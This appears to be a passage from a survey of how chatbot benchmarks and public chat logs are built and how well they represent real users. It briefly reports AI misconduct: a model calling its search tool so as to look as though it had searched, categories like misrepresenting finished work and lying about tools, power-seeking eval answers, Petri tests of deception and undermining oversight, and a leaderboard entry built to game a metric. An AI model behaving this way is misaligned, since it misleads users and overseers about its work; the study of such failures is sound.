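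The dataset contains questions on the same topics written by people and by models, so the two sets can be compared directly. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* found that results often depended on whether a person or a model wrote the questions. Across the 16 categories, the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the answer associated with the tendency being tested differed between the two sets by an average of 23 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the average gap was 14 points. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, so the two sets support opposite conclusions about whether it tends to seek power.

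The questions also differed in content. Researchers can represent each question's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A straight line between these embeddings separated 99% of the power-seeking questions by whether a person or a model wrote them. The critics narrowed the gap in responses to 2–3 points by generating new questions with a newer model, but only after telling it which topics the human writers had covered. Even then, a line could separate 70% of the questions.

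The human-written questions were not necessarily better. Both sets contained errors such as missing answer options and wrong answer keys. The critics used GPT-4o-mini as a judge because it came from a different model family than the question writer. It gave the model-written questions an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. People have reached similar verdicts. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) had participants rate test items about what other people know and believe. They rated 200 model-written items above 50 crowdsourced ones, especially for coherence and lack of ambiguity, and level with or above 50 written by researchers. A model can therefore write clearer questions than a crowd does but still choose different subjects, and clarity ratings don't measure that difference.

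IFEval, a widely used test of following instructions, combines generation with checking by hand. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, listed 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as avoiding commas, answering entirely in lower case or using a word a set number of times. They then built 541 prompts in four steps:

1. Attach one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic request.
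2. Use a model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words.
3. Use a model to rephrase each prompt.
4. Check and edit every prompt by hand.

The program can score answers without a model judge, which removes one source of bias. But the random draw produces requests that few people would make. For example, one prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a 487-word limit on the answer. The set covers all 25 types, but how often each type appears doesn't reflect how often users ask for it. Zhou and colleagues say they plan to bring the prompts closer to real-world applications.

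### Why generated prompts follow a model's habits

The examples a model receives strongly influence what it writes. Wang and colleagues point out that seed examples about coding make new coding tasks more likely. Six of the eight examples in every call come from the original 175 seeds, so this influence does not fade as the dataset grows. Varied seeds therefore help, but the new tasks also reflect the seed writers' idea of what counts as varied.

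Sampling also affects what the model writes. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities, and developers often restrict the draw to likely words. Self-Instruct generated its instructions with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.5. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a value below 1 makes likely words even more likely. Top-p then keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their combined probability reaches the chosen value.

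Suppose that after "Write a" the next word is "poem" with probability 30%, "letter" with 25% and "story" with 20%, while 25 other words have 1% each. The temperature raises "poem" to about 40% and "letter" to about 31%. Together they pass 50%, so the model draws only from these two words, and every instruction is about a poem or a letter. The other words never appear, although they started with 45% of the probability. In practice the effect is weaker, because Self-Instruct also penalized words that had already appeared and changed the examples from call to call. A higher temperature, such as the 1.4 that Perez and colleagues used, also helps, but it only spreads the draw more evenly over words to which the model already gives some probability. It does not make their probabilities match what users ask, and Wang and colleagues expect Self-Instruct to work best for tasks common in GPT-3's training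 text.

Training a model as an assistant also affects the prompts it writes. Xu and colleagues suggest that Magpie works because chat models retain some of the prompts they were trained on. If so, Magpie's prompts reflect the mix of training prompts the developer chose, and Meta has not published its mix. They might resemble real use if the developer trained on real use, but outsiders can't check. Assistant training can also make a model a poor stand-in for a user. When Xu and colleagues extended Magpie to longer conversations, the models, especially the smaller one, sometimes confused the roles of user and assistant and needed a reminder.

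Filters then remove many of the prompts that don't fit. Evol-Instruct drops a prompt if ChatGPT's reply is under 80 words and contains "sorry". This tends to remove requests that the model refuses or can't handle, which are among the most useful prompts for a test. Zhu and colleagues discard generated prompts that meet fewer than three of their seven criteria because these tend to be unclear or ambiguous, but real users, including OpenAI's customers, also send unclear prompts. Filtering can also strengthen the influence of the seeds. In Li and colleagues' backtranslation study, the generated prompts averaged 352 characters before selection and 115 after it, while the volunteers' seed prompts averaged 148.

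A tester who picks the model that writes the fewest faulty questions may get a less varied test. *YourBench* (2025) had several models write test questions about supplied documents. After filtering, human reviewers found about 85% of the questions valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the document alone. But the models ranked differently on variety than on validity, and *YourBench* describes a trade-off between the two.

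Variety doesn't make a dataset representative either. Zhu and colleagues report that SynthQuestions has the highest Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains, of the synthetic datasets they compared. But they had to remove near-duplicates from the conversations they collected because so many people had asked for the same things. A dataset that reproduced those repetitions would have a lower Vendi score but be closer to what users send.

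## What do the well-known chat benchmarks contain?

In 2023 and 2024, developers often compared chatbots on the Vicuna test, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or WildBench. GPT-4 wrote the Vicuna questions, researchers wrote MT-Bench, and AlpacaEval combines prompts from five older test sets. Arena-Hard and WildBench use prompts from real users, but neither is a random sample of what those users asked.

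### The Vicuna test and MT-Bench

The research group LMSYS trained the chatbot Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. *Vicuna* (2023), the post announcing the chatbot, explains that LMSYS wanted a new test because good chatbots already handled the Self-Instruct team's 252 tasks so well that people struggled to tell their answers apart. LMSYS chose eight categories, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up). GPT-4 wrote difficult questions for each category, and LMSYS selected ten from each.

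GPT-4 also graded the answers out of 10. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored 638 points and ChatGPT scored 693. LMSYS put "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of its post, and a footnote described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". None of the test questions came from users, although Vicuna was trained on real users' conversations.

Three months later the group published a successor in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They wrote ten questions by hand for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for an x that makes f(x) zero.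 Since f(2) is 0, a model that gets the first part right already has an answer to the second. The second turn is the same regardless of the model's first answer.

Zheng and colleagues chose categories they considered common among users, but gave each the same number of questions regardless of its share of real use. This affects the average score because models differed more in some categories than in others. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), Vicuna lagged well behind in extraction, coding and mathematics. Those three categories make up three-eighths of the questions.

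### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, each a single message. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, assembled them from five public test sets.

| Source | Prompts | Share | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 31% | Researchers |
| OpenAssistant | 188 | 23% | Volunteers |
| Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley | 156 | 19% | People who had posted queries online |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 129 | 16% | Crowd workers |
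| Vicuna | 80 | 10% | GPT-4 |

AlpacaEval mixes crowdsourced, researcher-written, user-written and model-written prompts. The prompts include requests for help improving handwriting and for a rap version of Martin Luther King's most famous speech, and a question about what would have happened if Turing had not cracked Enigma.

Dubois and colleagues could not publish the real requests that visitors had typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model, so they used them as a guide in combining the public sets. To check the result, they picked 200 demo prompts by hand, leaving out personal details, unsafe content and questions about the chatbot itself. They then scored 11 systems on the combined set and on the demo prompts by how often each system's answers beat an OpenAI model's. The win rates on the two sets matched closely (r² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship).

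This is good evidence that AlpacaEval could stand in for the demo when comparing those 11 systems. But the systems ranged from a base model with no instruction training, which won 11% of its comparisons, to GPT-4, which won 79%. Quite different sets of prompts could rank systems that far apart in the same order. The check also wasn't fully independent, since the demo had guided the choice of prompts. Dubois and colleagues describe even the demo prompts as relatively simple.

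Lin and colleagues classified AlpacaEval's prompts when they built WildBench. More than half are requests for information, while 6% involve coding and 3% mathematics. More than 20 are for recipes, almost as many as involve mathematics. The benchmark's documentation, Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval*, warns that the instructions may not represent advanced uses of language models.

### Arena-Hard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Many of its prompts, such as "hi", are useless for comparing models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built a pipeline called BenchBuilder to find harder ones, and used it to make the 500-prompt benchmark Arena-Hard. The pipeline works as follows:

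1. Start with 200,000 prompts and remove duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and prompts that are not in English.
2. Turn each prompt into an embedding and group similar prompts, which gives about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4-Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt scores one point for each.
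4. Discard prompts that score below 6 and topics that average below 5. More than 500 topics remain.
5. Pick 250 of those topics at random and draw two prompts from each.

(The original announcement by Arena, as the website is now called, gives a stricter cut-off of 6 for topics.)

The pipeline runs without human reviewers. To check GPT-4-Turbo's labels, Li and colleagues compared them with the majority label from three other models on 200 prompts and found 85.6% agreement. Different models' labels for these qualities are therefore largely consistent, but the comparison doesn't show whether the qualities matter to users.

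The fourth step removes most of the prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75,000 Arena prompts by how many of the seven qualities they had, and only 17.9% reached the six needed to pass. "Who was the president of the US in 1975" has four, so it fails, while a task that involves counting the faces in each frame of a video has all seven. The step also removes whole topics. "Flirty Texting Strategies" scores low, while game development and mathematical proofs score high.

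Arena-Hard's selection criteria make it harder to include prompts from users who want help with something like a text message. A prompt that calls for neither technical accuracy nor problem-solving cannot pass, and only 39% of the 75,000 prompts called for the first and 35% for the second. This probably explains much of the benchmark's concentration on coding and debugging, which Lin and colleagues put at over 57% of its prompts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects.

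The last step also ignores demand, since each chosen topic supplies two prompts however many visitors raised it.

### WildBench

WildBench began with the million conversations in WildChat. Lin and colleagues filtered them in this order:

1. **Length:** remove requests under 10 tokens or over 3,000 (a token is a word or part of one).
2. **Turns:** remove conversations with more than five turns, which tend to wander between topics.
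3. **Language:** keep only English.
4. **Toxicity:** remove toxic conversations, because the test is not about content moderation.
5. **Near-duplicates:** compare embeddings and remove requests whose similarity to another exceeds 0.9.
6. **Users:** keep only the last conversation from each device.
7. **Difficulty:** drop the tasks that all three raters (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) found easy, then draw 1,500.
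8. **Human review:** have people remove nonsensical tasks, with the help of GPT-4-Turbo's summaries of what each user wanted. This leaves 1,024.

Several of these filters change whom the set represents even before prompts are selected for difficulty. "What is the capital of Australia?", one of AlpacaEval's prompts, has about seven tokens and would fail the length rule. The language rule excludes everyone who writes to a chatbot in a language other than English. Removing near-duplicates hides how common each request was, as it did for SynthQuestions.

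The device rule changes the unit of the sample from conversations to devices, so someone who used the chatbot every day counts no more than someone who tried it once. A tester who wants every user to count equally might prefer this, but the resulting sample can differ from the traffic a chatbot receives.

The requests selected for WildBench are long. The final user message averages 979 characters, compared with 406 in Arena-Hard, 202 in MT-Bench and 165 in AlpacaEval. Including earlier turns raises WildBench's average to 3,402 characters.

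Lin and colleagues sort WildBench's tasks into 12 categories and describe the benchmark as more balanced than AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard. Balance helps with coverage, but the case that WildBench is representative depends on its attempt to follow WildChat's mix of tasks, and the filters make that match uncertain.

### What happens to the mix when testers select hard prompts

Suppose a log contains n kinds of request, with shares w₁ to wₙ, and that a difficulty filter keeps a proportion p₁ of the first kind, p₂ of the second and so on. After filtering, the share of kind k is

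wₖpₖ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

A filter preserves the mix of requests only if it keeps the same proportion of each kind. An invented log of 1,000 prompts might contain 200 coding requests, 300 writing requests and 500 factual questions. If the filter keeps 80 of the coding requests (40%), 30 of the writing requests (10%) and 25 of the factual questions (5%), the test will have 135 prompts. Coding makes up 20% of the log but 59% of the test.

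Reweighting can restore each category's original share, but the sample will still contain only the hardest 40% of users' coding prompts and the hardest 5% of their factual questions.

Hard prompts can also make the gap between models look larger than it would to most users. Li and colleagues sampled 50 Arena prompts at each quality score and had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model. GPT-4's advantage grew as the score rose, and two other pairs of models showed a similar trend. A user with mostly simple requests would have seen less difference between the models than Arena-Hard suggests.

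### Why benchmark makers select them anyway

Developers use benchmarks to choose between models, and a prompt that every model answers well doesn't help them choose. If two models tie on 80% of a 500-prompt test, only the other 100 provide evidence about which is better. Adding prompts would help, but every answer costs money to generate and grade.

Li and colleagues measure how well a test distinguishes models by its separability, the share of model pairs whose scores have 95% confidence intervals that do not overlap. Among 20 leading models from April 2024, MT-Bench separated 22.6% of pairs and Arena-Hard 87.4%. The gap is due to the number of questions as well as their difficulty, because Arena-Hard has more than six times as many.

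Comparing selected prompts with a random sample of the same size isolates the effect of selection better. Li and colleagues drew two random sets of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They also used BenchBuilder to select 250 prompts from WildChat and compared them with 250 random ones. Rank correlation in the table below is 1 when a test ranks the models in the same order as Arena visitors' votes.

| Prompts | Model pairs separated | Rank correlation with Arena votes |
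|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 80.5% | 0.95 |
| Random Arena sample 1 | 74.7% | 0.65 |
| Random Arena sample 2 | 76.3% | 0.73 |
| BenchBuilder selection from WildChat | 86.7% | 0.92 |
| Random WildChat sample | 75.6% | 0.46 |

(Arena-Hard's separability is lower here than in the earlier comparison because GPT-4-Turbo judged each prompt once instead of twice.)

Selection separated somewhat more pairs, but its main benefit was a ranking much closer to the voters'. This is surprising for the Arena samples, since a random sample of a site's prompts ought to be a good guide to its visitors' votes. It may be because GPT-4-Turbo, rather than the visitors, graded the answers in these tests. When both answers to an easy question are adequate, a model judge may choose between them for reasons that people don't share. That would be a good reason to give a model judge hard prompts, but it wouldn't make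 those prompts representative of visitors' requests, even if they predict the voters' ranking better.

### Which of these tests are still in use?

The published scores are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o led Arena-Hard, with win rates of 79.3% and 79.2% against an early version of GPT-4. GPT-4o also topped WildBench's leaderboard that September. LMSYS had moved on from the Vicuna test by June 2023, though AlpacaEval still includes its questions.

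According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software vendor Klu, AlpacaEval's official leaderboard stopped in December 2024, and an entry designed to game the metric ranks at the top. Testers can still run the benchmark through toolkits such as EvalScope, whose default judge is a 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo.

Arena-Hard has stayed in use longer. Wizwand's results page *Open-ended Writing on ArenaHard* includes scores from May 2026. Researchers also use a second version, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists its creative writing separately from its hard prompts.

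The Arena website compares current models live instead of using a fixed set of prompts. It added models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It now has separate leaderboards for text, web search, coding and agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks. One agent score measures how reliably a model issues commands to a computer, which none of the five older tests measured.

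Arena still ranks models separately on difficult prompts. In November 2025 it added an Expert leaderboard based on 5.5% of its prompts, according to the *Leaderboard Changelog* of LMArena, the site's previous name. Its existing Hard category covered about a third. The same update added eight occupational leaderboards, including medicine and law, so doctors no longer have to rely on an average that includes programmers' requests.

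Makers of new fixed tests filter similarly. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) gathered about 24,600 instructions for *IF-RewardBench*, a test of model judges. They had language models score the instructions for quality and complexity, and kept only those that scored highly on both. Further selection and checking reduced the set to 842. At one stage they balanced the instructions by the number and type of constraints. They described the resulting 2,459 as having "high representativeness", but this kind of balancing improves coverage of the constraint types.

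## How well do public chat logs stand for all users?

Critics who call a benchmark unrepresentative usually compare it with a chat log, so their argument depends on how well the log represents users. Public logs are convenience samples too. Each comes from a particular website or service and records only people who found it, accepted its terms and did not mind strangers reading what they typed. Researchers sometimes forget this. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI", although its analysis leaves out the conversations tagged as sexually explicit or adversarial.

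### How researchers gathered the public logs

ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users posted conversations for others to read. Any ChatGPT user could contribute, but people chose which conversations to post, and they were more likely to choose a funny mistake or an impressive poem than a question about a rash.

LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from about 210,000 users of the website where LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena. Someone comparing models there may test them with a riddle whose answer they already know. The site had less to offer people already happy with their chatbot. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site's visitors also asked more technical questions than the wider public does.

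Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected *WildChat* by offering free access to two chatbots in exchange for data. One ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and both were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then a second message that read, "By clicking OK, I agree that my data may be published or shared" (quoted in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service recorded just over a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses.

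WildChat's free access to GPT-4 probably appealed most to people who did not want to pay for it or could not get ChatGPT at all. Judging by IP addresses, 30% of its users were in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT at the time. Employees who needed to summarize a confidential contract had good reason not to use WildChat, because their chats could be made public.

Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, says the service mostly attracted developers and other people connected to IT, so the data often leans toward technology. This lean is hard to see in the breakdown by task, perhaps because people who work with computers also use chatbots for other things. Zhao and colleagues classified the first turns of 1,000 sampled English conversations and found that only 6.7% were about coding, while 61.9% fell under "assisting or creative writing".

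The three logs differ in other ways that reflect how people came to be in them.

| Log | Conversations | Turns in English | User turns flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 94,145 | 92% | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 78% | 3.08% |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 | 53% | 6.05% |

ShareGPT and WildChat both record conversations with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI's moderation software flagged a nearly forty times larger share of WildChat as toxic. Of the toxic user turns it found in WildChat, 88.5% were sexual, and few people would post a sexual conversation publicly, as ShareGPT's users did with theirs. Ai2 suggests that anonymity may have encouraged WildChat's users to have conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. The rate in ordinary use could be well above ShareGPT's and well below WildChat's.

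A few heavy users can also distort a log. In WildChat, 211 users sent the same jailbreak prompt (a text meant to trick a model into breaking its rules) a total of 3,903 times. Counting conversations gives each of them, on average, about 18 times the weight of someone who had one conversation.

Newer collections update these samples, but their users are still self-selected. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) uses ShareChat, a set of publicly shared conversations from five chatbots that runs to October 2025. In the version the paper describes, 94,086 of the 129,584 conversations came from ChatGPT and 911 came from Claude. The paper also uses an extended version of WildChat that runs to July 2025.

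Researchers can also pay people for their chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on more than 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 volunteers had sent to ChatGPT and Gemini. Such histories include everyday requests too dull to post. But people who will sell their histories to researchers may differ from those who won't, and these volunteers all lived in the United States.

Pooling datasets is another option. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier collections. This should improve coverage, but the mix depends on how many conversations each source supplied.

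### What companies find in their own records

Chatbot companies can sample from everyone who uses their products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of this kind, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the messages by topic, using the ten preceding messages as context. Nobody on the team read any of the messages. To check the sorting, the researchers compared the model's labels with people's labels on public conversations from WildChat.

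ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, several thousand times as many as WildChat recorded. But the sample of ChatGPT users leaves out business and education plans, people who gave their age as under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. It therefore contains little information about schoolchildren or office workers on company accounts.

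Anthropic studies conversations with its Claude models through a tool called Clio, now renamed Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The researcher sees only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each. To protect privacy, Anthropic hides topics that come from too few people or appear in too few conversations. The results can therefore describe common uses of Claude, but they can't be used to check whether a benchmark covers rare ones.

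Anthropic (2026) used such methods for the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude. It sorted conversations by their main output. The table compares its figures with those for ChatGPT and WildChat, using the closest category in each study.

| Use | WildChat, 2023–24 | ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Claude, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.7% | 4.2% | About a sixth (code and technical work) |
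| Writing | 61.9% (assisting or creative writing) | 24% | About a third (written deliverables) |
| Advice | 13.6% (analysis or explaining decisions) | 29% (practical guidance) | 11% (guidance) |
| Information | 6.3% (factual questions) | 24% | 17% (explanations) |

(The ChatGPT figure for coding covers the whole period, and the other three are for mid-2025. The Claude figures include Cowork, a product for longer tasks, but not the programming tool Claude Code.)

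The rows match only loosely because OpenAI's categories describe what the user asked for, while Anthropic's describe what Claude produced. A student's question about how vaccines work might count as practical guidance in the ChatGPT column, because OpenAI puts tutoring there, and as an explanation in the Claude column. Tutoring alone makes up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, so these classification decisions can move a large share of use from one row to another.

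Studies of work differ in the same way. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares how three companies matched conversations to O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. Anthropic used the database's specific tasks, which it grouped into its own hierarchy, while Microsoft and OpenAI used broader work activities. The three companies also used different models to do the matching.

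Some of the differences between chat logs probably reflect real differences in use. Chatterji and colleagues report that programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT use, whereas an earlier Anthropic study put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Anthropic study including only conversations that might involve an occupation. A later Anthropic report still found that most of the top tasks on Claude were related to coding. A benchmark that matched Claude's users would therefore need far more programming than one that matched ChatGPT's.

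### Usage changes with the month and the product

Even within ChatGPT, the mix of uses changed substantially in a year. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of messages to 24%, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%, and technical help fell from 12% to about 5%. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to coding agents and to software that calls OpenAI's models directly, neither of which appears in ChatGPT's records. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. OpenAI (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use followed past trends in the first quarter of 2026.

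Usage also varies over shorter periods. Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A log from a single week, like those used in earlier editions of Anthropic's index, can miss such changes.

Anthropic also warns that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI", because Claude now does much of its work as an agent. The product affects how people write their requests as well as what they ask for. A typical conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while a typical Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A test built from chat logs would represent the back-and-forth way of working but provide little information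 about the single-prompt one.

### WildChat and ChatGPT in the same categories

A fairer comparison would apply the same categories to a public log and a company's records. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It uses the categories and classifier prompts from the ChatGPT study to sort 37,845 conversations from Australian internet addresses in the extended WildChat, then compares each category's share with OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT worldwide.

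| Share of use | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Asks for a task to be done | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asks for information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Writing makes up a third of these conversations, compared with 61.9% in Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of WildChat. The countries and dates differ, but a gap this large suggests that much of the earlier figure reflects a broad definition of writing.

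Ma and colleagues suggest that the differences from ChatGPT may reflect how Australians use chatbots, though they caution that the comparison is only descriptive. WildChat's unusual users are at least as likely an explanation. In samples of 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four other countries, the share related to work was 40.9% in the United Kingdom, 51.0% in the United States, 53.0% in Canada and 83.8% in China, all above the worldwide figure for ChatGPT. Different definitions may add to the gap, since Ma and colleagues count academic and technical activity as work, while OpenAI's classifier is worded in terms of work or employment.

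Other figures suggest an unusual group of users. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the Australian conversations and Yoruba for 3.1%, far more than the share of Australians who speak them. Self-expression, which includes greetings and small talk, generally made up less than 10% of conversations until late 2024 but reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues interpret the rise as people turning to ChatGPT for more personal matters. But the conversations labelled as greetings and small talk averaged only 1.05 turns, so a few people or automated programs that repeatedly said hello could have produced much of the rise. Counting users instead of conversations would help to check this.

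WildChat leans more towards casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights. The groups couldn't read the conversations, so they first tried out their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's casual and creative lean. One group, from Stanford University, found that people handed over consequential tasks, defined as tasks that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of the Claude conversations.

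WildChat therefore looks more work-oriented than ChatGPT and more casual than Claude. No single correction would make it representative of chatbot users in general, because different services have such different users.

### Can WildChat predict how models fail in real use?

An unrepresentative chat log may still be good enough for some purposes. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether old public conversations from WildChat could predict how often a current model misbehaves in ChatGPT. They did this at OpenAI, where they could compare WildChat with private records.

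Researchers took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models write a new final answer to each. The models were o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the answers for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as material that encourages self-harm, and eight were misconduct, such as making up facts or claiming to have had real-world experiences. The researchers compared the failure rates with the same models' rates in ChatGPT, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

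For the three newest models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of roughly three on average. If the rate predicted from WildChat were 10 failures per 100,000 answers, an error of that size would put the real rate at about 3 or 30. Across all five models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so the real rate for a prediction of 10 could be as low as about 1 or as high as about 110.

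Even with errors of that size, WildChat could separate common failures from rare ones, because the failure rates spanned four orders of magnitude. It was less useful for choosing between similar models. In the companion paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

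Williams and colleagues also show how much of the error comes from using WildChat. When they ran the same procedure on recent ChatGPT conversations, the average error for the three newest models was a factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat, though the two publications calculate some figures differently. Even conversations from ChatGPT's own users gave imperfect predictions, partly because the test setup did not fully reproduce ChatGPT. The extra error from WildChat is small, given that its data was two to three years old and came from volunteers.

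WildChat prompts could also reveal a failure peculiar to one model. GPT-5.1 Thinking had learned to call its search tool as if it were a calculator, apparently because this made it look as though it had searched. It did this about as often on WildChat prompts as in ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models by how often they showed each kind of failure, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57 between WildChat and real use. The models would not have kept even this much of their order if WildChat's prompts alone had determined the failure rates.

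These results don't show that WildChat has the right mix of requests. A log can misrepresent what people ask and still predict failures well if the failures depend little on the subject. For example, if a model made up facts in 1% of its answers to every kind of request, any mix would predict a rate of 1%. The quality of answers may depend much more on the subject.

The private records also have gaps. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and they excluded company accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Their test therefore shows how well WildChat predicts failures only in the remaining ChatGPT conversations.

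### Larger errors for agents

WildChat did much worse on the six of the eight kinds of misconduct most closely tied to tool use. These include misrepresenting finished work, lying about tools and promising to carry on with a task in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure can't come from the same kind of average as the rest, because the average error for all eight kinds was only 3.6. A few extreme errors on very rare failures may explain the difference. A separate statistical measure designed for rare events also found significantly larger errors in the six categories.

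The poor results here are unsurprising, because little in WildChat resembles the work of an agent, which can make hundreds of tool calls during one task. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The private records in this comparison came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, OpenAI's coding product. WildChat could be an even weaker guide to how models fail in Codex.

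Outside researchers also can't usually see a model's private reasoning. Withholding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misconduct only from 3.6 to 4.0, but made predictions of concealed uncertainty about three times worse. It is hard to tell from the answer alone whether a model is concealing uncertainty.

### The agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with a synthetic test using Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misconduct, such as deceiving people or undermining oversight. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag every answer with any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of what to look for.

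Eleven of these models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores. Their rankings on WildChat and Petri were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and the same order for 53 of the 55 pairs. This was unexpected, since the WildChat prompts came from ordinary users and the Petri prompts were written by a model to provoke bad behavior.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. Everyday answers may reflect a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or refusing harmless requests, in which case both tests measure general quality. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct.

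Release dates may also explain some of the agreement between the two sets of scores. Both follow a similar trend over time, and two tests on which newer models score better will agree on much of the ranking even if they measure different things. The researchers also had to use release dates to identify some unlabelled points on the Petri chart, so a few of the matches could be wrong.

Another weakness of the WildChat ranking is that an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's models alongside their competitors. The judge was not told which model had written each answer, but Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it might still favour models trained on similar policies. When they repeated the judging with o3, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same bias. The match with Petri is better evidence against strong favouritism, because a judge that greatly favoured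 OpenAI's models should have produced a different ranking from a tool built by a competitor.

### What no log can show

Even the combined records of every chatbot would leave out the people who don't use one. ChatGPT's weekly users in July 2025 amounted to about 10% of the world's adults. Early users can also be unrepresentative of later ones. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, the figure was 48%. WildChat began collecting conversations in April 2023, less than five months after the launch.

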